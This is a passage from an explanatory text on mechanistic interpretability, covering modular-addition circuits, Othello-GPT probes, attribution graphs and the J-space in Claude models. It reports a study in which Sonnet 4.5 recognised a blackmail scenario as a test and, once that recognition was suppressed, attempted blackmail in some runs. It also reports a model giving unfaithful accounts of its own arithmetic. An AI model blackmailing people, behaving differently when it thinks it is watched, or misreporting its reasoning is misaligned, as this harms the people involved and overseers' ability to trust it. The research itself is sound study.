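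Adolfi and colleagues distinguish global circuits, which match the network on all possible inputs, from local circuits, which match it on a finite list, and they proved that questions about the two kinds differ in difficulty. Hadad and colleagues used verification software to guarantee that circuits in standard vision models from the verification literature match the network across a continuous range of inputs. Circuits that earlier methods had found by testing samples could stop matching after tiny changes to the input. Finding one working circuit also does not show that the network has no other. In the toy network, component 1 alone does the whole job, but so do components 2 and 4 together.

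### A network that adds by rotation

Examples are the best way to settle whether training ever produces a mechanism that people can understand. The most thoroughly studied example is a small transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). The network adds two numbers between 0 and 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113. This is like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, except that the clock has 113 hours. The network had more than 200,000 weights and was trained on 30% of all possible sums. At first it memorised those sums and failed on the others, but much later in training it began to get the others right too.

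Nanda and colleagues found that the network places each number on a circle and adds by rotating. A point on a circle at angle *A* has the coordinates cos *A* and sin *A*. If *A* is the angle for the first number and *B* the angle for the second, the sum belongs at the angle *A* + *B*. We can calculate its coordinates from those of the two numbers with the standard identities:

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

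sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*

A full turn leads back to the starting point, so the remainder takes care of itself. To choose an answer, the network gives every candidate a score. If *C* is the candidate's angle, the score is

cos(*A* + *B* − *C*) = cos(*A* + *B*) cos *C* + sin(*A* + *B*) sin *C*.

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *C* points in the same direction as *A* + *B*, which means the candidate is the right answer.

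On an ordinary clock with 12 hours, each hour is 30 degrees. To add 9 and 5, we start with the angles 270° and 150°. Their cosines are 0 and −0.866, and their sines are −1 and 0.5. The identities give

cos(*A* + *B*) = 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(*A* + *B*) = (−1) × (−0.866) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.866.

Candidate 2, at 60°, has the highest score, 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.866 × 0.866 = 1, so it is the answer. Its neighbours 1 and 3 each score 0.866, and candidate 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

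With 113 positions on the circle, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's score of 1. The network solves this by using several circles, on which the numbers advance by different step sizes, so a wrong answer that comes close on one circle may score much lower on others. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed in most detail uses five circles, with steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 positions. If we simply add up the scores from these circles, the right answer gets 5, and a candidate that is off by one gets about −2.

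Nanda and colleagues tested this account in several ways, any of which could have refuted it. They broke down the lists of numbers that the network assigns to its inputs into waves of different frequencies, each corresponding to one step size. Only a handful of the 56 possible frequencies were prominent. Simple formulas made of sines and cosines closely matched the activations of most neurons in the middle of the network. Removing the components at the key frequencies sharply increased the network's errors, while removing the others slightly improved its performance.

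The example disproves the claim that training never produces a mechanism people can understand, since the network's more than 200,000 weights implement a procedure that fits into three formulas. It does not show that such mechanisms are common. The task has an elegant mathematical structure, and a model that writes film reviews may contain nothing comparable. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, mention the network's strategy as one that researchers understood only in retrospect.

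### Other ways to add

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained more networks on the same kind of task and found that some add differently. They named the procedure above the Clock and the alternative the Pizza, because the Pizza uses points inside the circle as well as on its rim. A Pizza network first averages the two points. For 9 and 5, the average of (0, −1) and (−0.866, 0.5) is (−0.433, −0.25), which lies at 210°, halfway between 270° and 150°. Doubling this angle gives 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or two o'clock again.

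The shortcut fails when the points for the two numbers lie opposite each other, as those for 9 and 3 do, because their average is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. A Pizza network needs its other circles to handle such pairs, and its score for the right answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are. A Clock network's score does not depend on this distance, and Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the two kinds apart. They also found that small changes in the design or the random starting weights could lead a network to learn a different procedure, and that some networks ran several procedures in parallel.

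Two networks can therefore give the same answers using different procedures, and an account that is true of one may be false of the other. This helps the case for meaningful claims, because researchers would not conclude that every network that adds correctly uses the Clock. It also makes it harder to show that an account is complete, since evidence for one procedure does not rule out a second one running alongside it.

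In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found related structure in three mid-sized language models that nobody had trained specifically to add. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that the models represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a spiral staircase. Height corresponds to the size of the number, and the position around the axis repeats at regular intervals, for example every ten numbers, so that 27 and 37 line up. Interventions on the activations indicated that the models use this helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that the models add using a version of the Clock.

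Anthropic researchers described a somewhat different arrangement in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the rough size of the sum while another computes its last digit, 5, and together they give 95. Both accounts cover a small part of what the models do, and neither is as exact as the one for the small network. But even if a model is far too large for us to understand as a whole, it can contain parts that we can describe and test.

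### The cost of stronger claims

Complexity affects some claims about a network far more than others. For the review model, the tests for information, use and misrepresentation might take a few thousand runs. If the model has ten times as many weights, each run takes roughly ten times as much computation, but the number of runs stays the same. The arguments from complexity give no reason to think that these tests are impossible or that their results would be meaningless.

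Complexity is a much bigger problem for a claim to know the whole mechanism. The description gets longer as more parts matter, so human memory becomes a real constraint, and if much of a network is incompressible, a short description will be wrong about many inputs. Edge cases, rare features and the difficulty of answering global questions make completeness claims, already the hardest to support, even harder to defend.

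Complexity could also make the weaker claims false if a network's handling of sentiment were as tangled as Wolfram's grids. Researchers would have to experiment on the activations to find out, as with the error theory that Harding mentions.

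## How can activations show what a network represents?

Since 2022, researchers have run many of the relevant experiments on one small network, Othello-GPT. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained it only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, starting with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and all trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the discs' current colours, which keep changing during the game.

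The network is a transformer with eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The lists contain only names of squares, such as D6 or E3, and no information about colours, rows or flipping. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, about a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still 0.02%, so memorised games do not explain the network's accuracy.

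The network might play legally because it tracks the board, or because it has learned a long list of correlations between moves. Its predictions fit both explanations, so Li and colleagues examined its activations.

### Reading the board with a probe

A probe is a small model trained to predict some property from a network's activations. Othello-GPT produces a list of 512 activations for each move in each layer. The probes used the list for the latest move to predict whether a given square was empty, black or white. A linear probe calculates

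*p* = softmax(*Wx*),

where *x* is the list of activations and *W* is a table of weights with three rows. Each row is a direction, like the sentiment direction in the review model, and yields one score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e*, about 2.718, to the power of each score and dividing by the total. If the scores for empty, black and white are 2, 1 and 0, the powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Training the probe changes only *W* and leaves the network as it is.

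A nonlinear probe adds a layer of neurons. It calculates *p* = softmax(*W*₁ ReLU(*W*₂*x*)), so it can detect combinations of activations that no weighted sum captures. Li and colleagues trained both kinds of probe and tested them on held-out positions. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong for about 47% of squares. The table shows the lowest error rate in any layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
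|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Even an untrained network passes on some information about which moves the players have made, so probes do better than guessing on it. The probes' results on a trained network should therefore be compared with their results on an untrained one. Training the network makes little difference to the linear probe's error rate, but it reduces the nonlinear probe's from 25.4% to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

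A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the linear probes had failed because they were trained on the wrong categories. The paper replaced black and white with "mine" and "yours", meaning the discs of the player about to move and those of the opponent. A linear probe for these categories classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the best layer, while one for black and white reached 75.0%.

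A linear probe cannot compute a disc's colour from whose disc it is and whose turn it is, although the two together determine it. Let *m* be 1 if the disc is mine (belongs to the player about to move) and −1 if it is yours, and let *t* be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when *m* and *t* are equal. Suppose the probe calculates *am* + *bt* + *c*, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases give *a* + *b* + *c* and −*a* − *b* + *c*, which add up to 2*c*, so *c* must be positive. The two white cases give *a* − *b* + *c* and −*a* + *b* + *c*, which also add up to 2*c*, so *c* must be negative, and no choice of weights satisfies both requirements.

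In hindsight, "mine" and "yours" are the more natural categories, because the rule for legal moves is the same for both players. But a network may encode information in categories that nobody has thought of, so a probe's failure is weak evidence that the information is missing.

### Is the probe doing the work?

A successful probe can also mislead. The list of moves determines the board, so a sufficiently powerful probe could work out the board itself from whatever record of the moves the activations contain. Hewitt and Liang (2019) raised this problem for language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They argued that an expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task as long as the activations preserve the input.

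Their remedy is to give the same probe a second task that it can learn only by memorising. Suppose the real task is to tell nouns from verbs. For the control task, we toss a coin once for each distinct word and label it A or B wherever it occurs. "River" might always be A and "sing" always B. Because the labels are random, the network cannot have learned a rule for them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

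Say we test two probes on 200 words. A linear probe gets 188 right on the real task and 124 on the control task, so its selectivity is 94% − 62% = 32 percentage points. A nonlinear probe gets 190 and 180 right, so its selectivity is 95% − 90% = 5 points. The nonlinear probe is more accurate on the real task, but its accuracy is weaker evidence about the activations, because a probe that can memorise so many arbitrary labels might also have memorised which words are nouns.

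Hewitt and Liang found almost exactly this pattern in ELMo, a language model from 2018. On a task with 45 parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% and a nonlinear one 97.3%, but the linear probe's selectivity was 26.0 points and the nonlinear probe's was 4.5. Cutting the nonlinear probe's extra layer from 1,000 neurons to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely affected its accuracy.

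Selectivity is imperfect. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels is due only to the probe. Activations that make words easy to tell apart help any probe look up the labels, so a high control score may partly reflect the activations. Control tasks remain in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as a check on probe accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method by assigning random labels to the positions of steps in a model's chain of reasoning instead of to words, because probes might exploit those positions.

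In the Othello experiments, the untrained network serves a similar purpose. If the nonlinear probe had computed the board itself, its error rate on the untrained network should have been much lower than 25.4%, unless random weights scramble the moves too badly. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" is too simple to simulate a game, so *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) considers the worry resolved. It is less certain how much training the network improves the linear probe's accuracy. Nanda and colleagues reported only 34% to 37% accuracy on an untrained network, which is worse than always guessing "empty" and far below Li and colleagues' figure of more than 70%.

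A probe might also succeed because most of the answer can be inferred from the input. In *How High Is 0.6?*, the independent researcher Garg (2026) proposed comparing each probe with a floor, the accuracy that simple facts about the input allow without the network. For Othello, Garg trained a predictor on who placed each disc and how long ago, without simulating flips. It classified about 80% of squares correctly as black, white or empty. The linear probe for these categories was only 74% accurate, so its score is no evidence that the network keeps track of flips. For "mine" and "yours", the floor was 81% and the linear probe reached about 99%. The moves fully determine the board, so the maximum is 100%, and the probe covered about 92% of the distance from the floor to the maximum. Garg acknowledges that a predictor with a rough rule for flips would raise the floor.

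The probe results support only the weakest claim about the inside of a network, that information is present. A network need not use the information that a probe can decode, as Garg notes, citing studies by Ravichander, Elazar and others. In an extreme example, a probe can read the state of almost three quarters of the squares from the activations of the untrained Othello-GPT, yet 93% of that network's top predictions are illegal moves.

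### Changing the board

Researchers test whether a network uses some information by changing the activations during a run and letting the network compute the rest from the altered values. The review model can illustrate the main kinds of intervention. Its direction was (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activations 0.5, 2.0 and −1.0 gave a value of 1.9.

| Intervention | In the example | New activations | New value |
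|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting | Subtract 1.9 times the direction | −0.64, 0.48, −1.0 | 0 |
| Patching | Swap in the value from another review, here −1.0 | −1.24, −0.32, −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Adding | Add twice the direction | 1.7, 3.6, −1.0 | 3.9 |

Deleting is Harding's test of whether the model uses the information. Patching tests whether the difference between two reviews reaches the output through this part of the network. Researchers often swap whole lists of activations between runs rather than a single value. Adding tests whether moving the activations along the direction is enough to change the label as expected. Any of these tests can mislead, because an intervention can put a network into a state that no ordinary input would produce.

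Li and colleagues wanted to change the colour of a single disc on the encoded board. They used the arithmetic of training in reverse, keeping the probe's weights fixed and adjusting the activations:

*x*′ = *x* − *α* ∂*L*/∂*x*.

Here *L* measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board, and *α* is the step size. Repeating the step moves the activations until the probe outputs the new colour. An edit to a single layer has some effect, but Li and colleagues had to edit several layers in turn, because the later layers draw on the earlier moves again and partly restore the original board. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the network's activations to scratch paper that many layers write on and read from.

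If the network uses the encoded board, its predictions should switch to the moves legal on the altered board. If that board allows eight moves, for example, we take the network's eight most probable predictions and count one error for each illegal move among them and one for each legal move missing from them. The table gives the average number of errors per case, based on 1,000 cases for each of Li and colleagues' two sets of boards and 1,000 in Nanda and colleagues' benchmark.

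| Change to the encoded board | Errors without the edit | Errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change one disc, board reachable in legal play (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change one disc, board unreachable in legal play (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip one disc by adding a direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase one disc by adding a direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

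Every illegal prediction displaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and an average of 0.12 errors means that the predictions matched the altered board perfectly in at least 94% of cases. The unreachable boards are a particularly hard test because they cannot have appeared in training. A disturbance unrelated to the board would not be expected to produce exactly the moves that are legal on the altered board.

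Nanda and colleagues obtained their results with a much simpler edit. To turn an opponent's disc into one of the mover's own, they added the "mine" direction for that square to the activations in every layer. Their results count against the suspicion that Li and colleagues' step-by-step adjustments had found an obscure quirk of the network, because adding a single direction gives far less opportunity to find one.

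These experiments support the claim that the network uses the information, at least when it predicts legal moves. They also partly support the claim that the encoded board has content and can misrepresent. After an edit, the encoded board no longer matches the game, and the network's predictions follow the encoded board. A more direct test, suggested by Harding's third condition, would be to correct the encoded board when the network makes a mistake of its own and see whether this corrects the move. The network trained on random games makes few mistakes, so the one trained on championship games, which chose an illegal move in 5.17% of cases, would be a better subject.

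To find which squares of the encoded board mattered for a particular move, Li and colleagues also changed each one in turn and measured how much the move's probability fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares with a large effect were exactly those that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned from players trying to win.

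### A world model or a bundle of rules

Li and colleagues described their finding as evidence of a world model, roughly an internal stand-in for the state of something, which the network updates and uses to produce its outputs. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises this account as a two-step procedure in which the network updates its encoding of the board, then uses it to predict legal moves. A sceptic could reply that the network has a large collection of local rules, each covering some squares in some situations, and that the encoded board is only one of its resources.

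Nanda and colleagues worked out parts of the mechanism. They found that attention in the first layer passes on which squares the players have already used, and so which are empty. A probe for empty squares was right 76.8% of the time before this step and 98.9% afterwards. They also found directions for the discs that the latest move had flipped. Subtracting the direction for one of those discs shifted the network's predictions towards those for a board on which it had not flipped. This worked less well than changing colours directly, with 0.49 errors per case. How the network gets from moves and flips to a complete board remained open.

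Nanda and colleagues used the probes to find the first layer that correctly encoded all 64 squares. They also decoded move predictions from each layer to find the first with a correct list of legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the correct list sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more frequent towards the end. This is their hardest result to reconcile with the two-step account, because a network that always derived its moves from a complete board could not have the correct list first. They suggested that simpler rules may suffice late in the game, when few squares are empty and a larger share of them are legal moves.

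When the researchers edited the encoded board in 1,000 late-game positions, however, the predictions still followed the edits, with only 0.11 errors per case. The network therefore seems to use both the board and some shortcuts, and as with circuits, finding one mechanism did not rule out others. The evidence still supports the claim that the network uses the encoded board, but it contradicts the claim that every prediction goes through a complete board.

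Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, looked for evidence that does not depend on probes. They trained seven different language models on Othello games. With the full set of random games, each model chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time, but this rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when the models had to produce two moves in a row. They then looked for a linear mapping from one model's activations to another's. After the mapping, the similarity between different models' activations ranged from 69% to 97%, where 100% would mean that the lists of activations point in the same direction. They consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier work provided.

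The comparison is probably weaker evidence. It shows that the models have something in common, but not that they share a representation of the board. They all processed the same kind of games and had to produce the same kind of output. The activations came from the last layer, where a list of likely next moves could account for much of the similarity. The models had also seen only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still chose illegal moves between 27% and 38% of the time, so high similarity did not require an accurate representation of the board. Landau and Keren's warning about similar activation patterns in different models also applies here.

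*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) poses a more serious challenge. It examines what a network relies on when it learns a new task from very little data. For example, we can randomly assign each Othello board a label of 0 or 1, retrain the network on a few lists of moves labelled according to the boards they lead to, and then test it on other lists. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board. A network that uses the board to generalise should give such lists the same label, and it should not systematically give the same label to lists that lead to different boards.

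Vafa and colleagues repeat the procedure with many sets of random labels and calculate two scores. Suppose two lists that lead to the same board receive the same label in 9 out of 10 rounds. The score for respecting the board is then 0.9. If two lists that lead to different boards receive the same label in 8 out of 10 rounds, the score for distinguishing boards is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Independent coin tosses would differ half the time and give about 0.5, so a score of 0.2 indicates that the network treats the two boards as alike. Vafa and colleagues found that networks trained on Othello tend to generalise according to which next moves are legal, not according to the board itself. Networks trained on the orbits of planets behaved similarly. One predicted the orbits very well, but when the researchers retrained it to predict forces, the results implied a nonsensical law of gravity.

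This is compatible with the editing experiments. Li, Nanda and their colleagues studied how a network does the task it was built for, while Vafa and colleagues studied what it carries over to a different task after further training. A network could encode the board in its middle layers, use that encoding to find legal moves, and still generalise from the legal moves when it learns arbitrary labels. But the evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board is weaker by Yetman's standard, which requires a representation to help with many tasks, than by Harding's.

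Some commentators have drawn much larger conclusions from the early results. In 2023, the computer scientist Andrew Ng cited the Othello work in support of the view that large language models build world models, and he connected this to a qualified form of understanding. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the network itself uses the encoded board, so the experiments show more than a correlation that only a researcher could exploit. However, it argues that calling this a world model does not establish any further ability, because a system may reason well with a model it has already acquired and still have no way to acquire another.

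## What has been found inside large language models?

The researchers who studied Othello-GPT knew what to look for, because the rules of Othello determine what a player must keep track of. Nobody has a list of what a model must keep track of to answer questions, write poems and add numbers. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method that works without such a list, starting from a single answer and tracing back to the internal states that produced it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model.

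### Building an attribution graph

Single neurons make poor units for this kind of analysis, because many of them are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things which seem unrelated. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for the model's neuron blocks, called a cross-layer transcoder. It is a relative of the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features. In each layer, the transcoder computes

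*a* = JumpReLU(*Wx*),

where *x* is the model's list of activations, *W* is a table of weights, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The results *a* are the activations of the features. Each active feature then adds its own fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to the predicted output of the neuron blocks in that layer and all later ones. Training pushes the transcoder to predict those outputs accurately with few active features. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, which researchers label by reading the texts that activate them.

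To study one prompt, the researchers run the original model and freeze its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others. They also add the substitute's errors to it as unexplained terms, so that its activations and outputs match the original's exactly. One feature's influence on another is then its activation multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2.0 and a connection of 0.6 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", it contributes 1.2. If a "say a capital" feature also contributes 1.2, the total is 2.4.

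An attribution graph shows the features as nodes and these contributions as arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program keeps only the most influential parts. This typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Researchers then group related features by hand.

The error correction produces the exact match, so the match is not evidence that the substitute works the same way as the model. Without the correction, the best substitute for a smaller, 18-layer model picked the same next token as the original only 50% of the time, in a test that excluded tokens the original got wrong or predicted very confidently. A graph is therefore a hypothesis that the researchers have to test by intervening on the original model.

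### Capitals, rhymes and sums

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised the pair, as in Yetman's look-up table, or it might first identify the state. In the attribution graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues tested this by replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model's answer changed to "Sacramento".

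A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain this result. But the graph also contains direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route. The experiment supports the claim that the model uses a representation of Texas, but the shortcut means that the answer does not depend entirely on it.

The second case concerns rhyme. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had produced a word of the second line, which suggests that it planned the rhyme rather than improvising until it needed one. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model end the line with "habit" and change the words in the middle to suit. In 25 other poems, Lindsey and colleagues activated features for "rabbit"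 or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have missed the features.

Lindsey and colleagues prompted the model in English, French and Chinese for the opposite of "small". Of the 27 features in the groups they considered multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts. They then replaced the "antonym" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, and the model produced a synonym in the language of each original prompt. This is good evidence that part of the computation is shared. However, the intervention required six times the features' normal activation, so it put the network in a state that ordinary text would probably not produce. The shared features also connect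 more directly to English outputs than to outputs in other languages.

The clearest case of a gap between what a model does and what it reports is the addition of 36 and 59. The model combines a rough estimate with a separately computed last digit. When Lindsey and colleagues asked it how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The graph for its answer contained the same estimating and last-digit features as before, and no sign of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, since a model learns to write explanations by imitating explanations in text, but learns to add by a separate process.

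The feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 is also active in texts that contain no explicit sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's numbering counts from 1959, so the volume's year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The label "adds 6 and 9" thus predicted what would happen far outside arithmetic exercises, which is the kind of success that Yetman asks of a representation.

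A model's written working can be misleading too. In one test, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user claimed to have got 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5. The graph traced the 0.8 back to the user's answer, and when Lindsey and colleagues suggested other answers, the model's working changed to fit them.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. The published cases come from that quarter, so they can show that a mechanism exists but not how common it is. "Satisfying" is also subjective, and a researcher may be satisfied by a tidy explanation that is false. The interventions reduce this risk, particularly because the researchers labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects. Even the successful graphs cover a small fraction of what the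 model does, and they don't explain why attention moves information from one token to another. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, also judge that explanation methods are still far from explaining everything these models can do.

### The J-space

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a later Anthropic project, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for internal states that a model is disposed to put into words, working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured how a small change to the activations in one layer affects the model's final activations, for the current token and for later ones. They averaged these effects over a thousand prompts to capture a general disposition to produce a word rather than the effect of one particular context. For example, if raising one activation by 0.1 raises the score for "spider"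 by 0.3 in one text and by 0.1 in another, the slopes are 3 and 1, and their average is 2.

The result for each layer is a table of slopes, *J*, named after the Jacobian, the mathematical term for such a table. To read a list of activations *h*, we calculate

softmax(*W* norm(*Jh*)),

where norm rescales the list and *W* is the table the model itself uses to turn its final activations into scores for tokens. This method, the J-lens, yields a ranking of all tokens. It also gives every token a direction in each layer. The J-space consists of the activations that we can build by adding up a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

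For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the values along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left everything else unchanged, the model answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 questions of this kind, a swap produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

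Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then determines how many legs it has. If the "ant" direction simply contained a bit of the answer 6, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The J-lens selects directions by their influence on outputs, so changing those directions unsurprisingly changes what the model says. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also located concepts without the J-lens, by averaging activations over prompts that involve the same concept. They split each average into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, and swapped the two parts separately.

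| What they swapped | Model names an item it was told to think of: new item among the top five answers | Two-step question: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the concept | 5% | 28% |

The part inside the J-space made up only about 6–7% of the variation in the naming task and 10–15% in the two-step questions, but it accounted for most of the effect. When the researchers held the concept's J-space values fixed and swapped the rest, the 28% fell to 6%. Most of the information that distinguishes one concept from another is therefore present in the activations but contributes little to these answers.

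The information the model uses also depends on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one. The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so it must have other information about the language that is sufficient for continuing the text. Likewise, deleting the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token hardly affected sentiment classification, the review model's task, but at the strongest setting it reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero.

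Gurnee and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5 on the blackmail scenario that Salvaggio attributed to statistical patterns. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and the J-lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while it was processing the emails. After the researchers deleted the directions for these and related words, the share of runs in which the model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. In most of the others, it still declined on ethical grounds. The experiment provides no direct evidence about Claude Opus 4, the model in Salvaggio's example, but it identifies an internal difference that changes how often Sonnet 4.5 attempts blackmail.

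The J-lens can only name concepts that correspond to a single token, and some of its readouts make no sense to the researchers. A list such as "spider, legs, eight" does not show how the concepts are related. Swapping number words often failed, perhaps because the model represents small numbers in some other way.

### Disagreement about the global workspace

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that the brain consists of many specialised processes working in parallel and mostly unconsciously. In this theory, information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, which broadcasts it to the other processes. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space plays a similar functional role. They do not claim that it has the same architecture as the brain's workspace, and they take no position on whether models have experiences.

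Anthropic invited outside comments, published as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, welcomed the comparison but pointed out several differences. The brain sustains the contents of its workspace through loops of activity, while a transformer passes activations through its layers once per token. The J-space also seemed too large, with about 25 active directions compared with the three or four items people can hold in working memory. Later tests with lists of unrelated words suggested a smaller capacity of around six words at a time across the layers.

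Dehaene and Naccache also asked for evidence of ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of a single piece of content into the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues then fed the model mixtures of two country names. In the early layers, the activations changed gradually with the proportions, but from a little over a third of the way through the network, they jumped to match one country or the other.

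In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, distinguish three claims: that a model has some representations available for report and reasoning, that these representations form a unified stream, and that the stream is a workspace in the full sense of the theory. They find the evidence strong for the first claim and incomplete for the other two. The J-lens picks out directions that influence future tokens, so the wide influence of these directions could reflect how the researchers chose them rather than a shared mechanism.

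This objection seems right, and the theory also requires specialised modules, which the experiments did not show that the model has. But the objection does not undermine the results of the swap experiments. We can accept that Sonnet 4.5 represents a spider while answering the question about legs, whether or not it has a global workspace.

### Readouts in sentences

Some newer methods turn activations into sentences, which can express relations that a list of tokens cannot. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. A researcher might ask it, "What animal is the model thinking of?" In a natural language autoencoder, one part describes the activations without being given a question, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone.

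Language models are good at writing plausible descriptions, even ones with no basis in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues warn that these methods carry this additional risk, called confabulation, and need more resources than the J-lens. An oracle that detects a question about webs could output "spider" based on general knowledge, even if the model under study had never represented a spider.

Researchers can test an oracle on questions whose answers they already know, including questions about facts they have planted in a model by extra training. The autoencoder has a built-in check, since a description that omits too much will produce a poor reconstruction. But a good reconstruction does not prove that every sentence in the description is true. The description might mostly repeat the prompt, which is enough to reconstruct much of the activation, or the autoencoder's two parts might come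 to use ordinary words as a private code. Intervening on the model would be a stricter test. If we change "spider" to "ant" in the description and insert the reconstructed activations into the model, its answer should change from 8 to 6.

### The search for a truth direction

In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported directions in the activations of LLaMA models that separate true statements from false ones. Such directions might reveal when a model's output contradicts its own information. Probes trained on one kind of statement often worked on others. Shifting the activations along these directions could also make a model treat false statements as true, which is evidence that the model uses this information as well as containing it.

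Herrmann and Levinstein's negated sentences, on which Azaria and Mitchell's probes did little better than chance, are the main evidence on the other side. In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation. They proposed that the truth of a statement shifts the activations by

*τg* + *τnp*,

where *τ* is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and *n* is 1 for ordinary sentences and −1 for negated ones. The direction *g* tracks truth in general, and *p* tracks truth in a way that reverses under negation. In ordinary sentences, a true statement shifts the activations by *g* + *p*, so a probe trained only on these will tend to learn that combined direction. A true negated sentence shifts them by *g* − *p*. The probe's value then changes by

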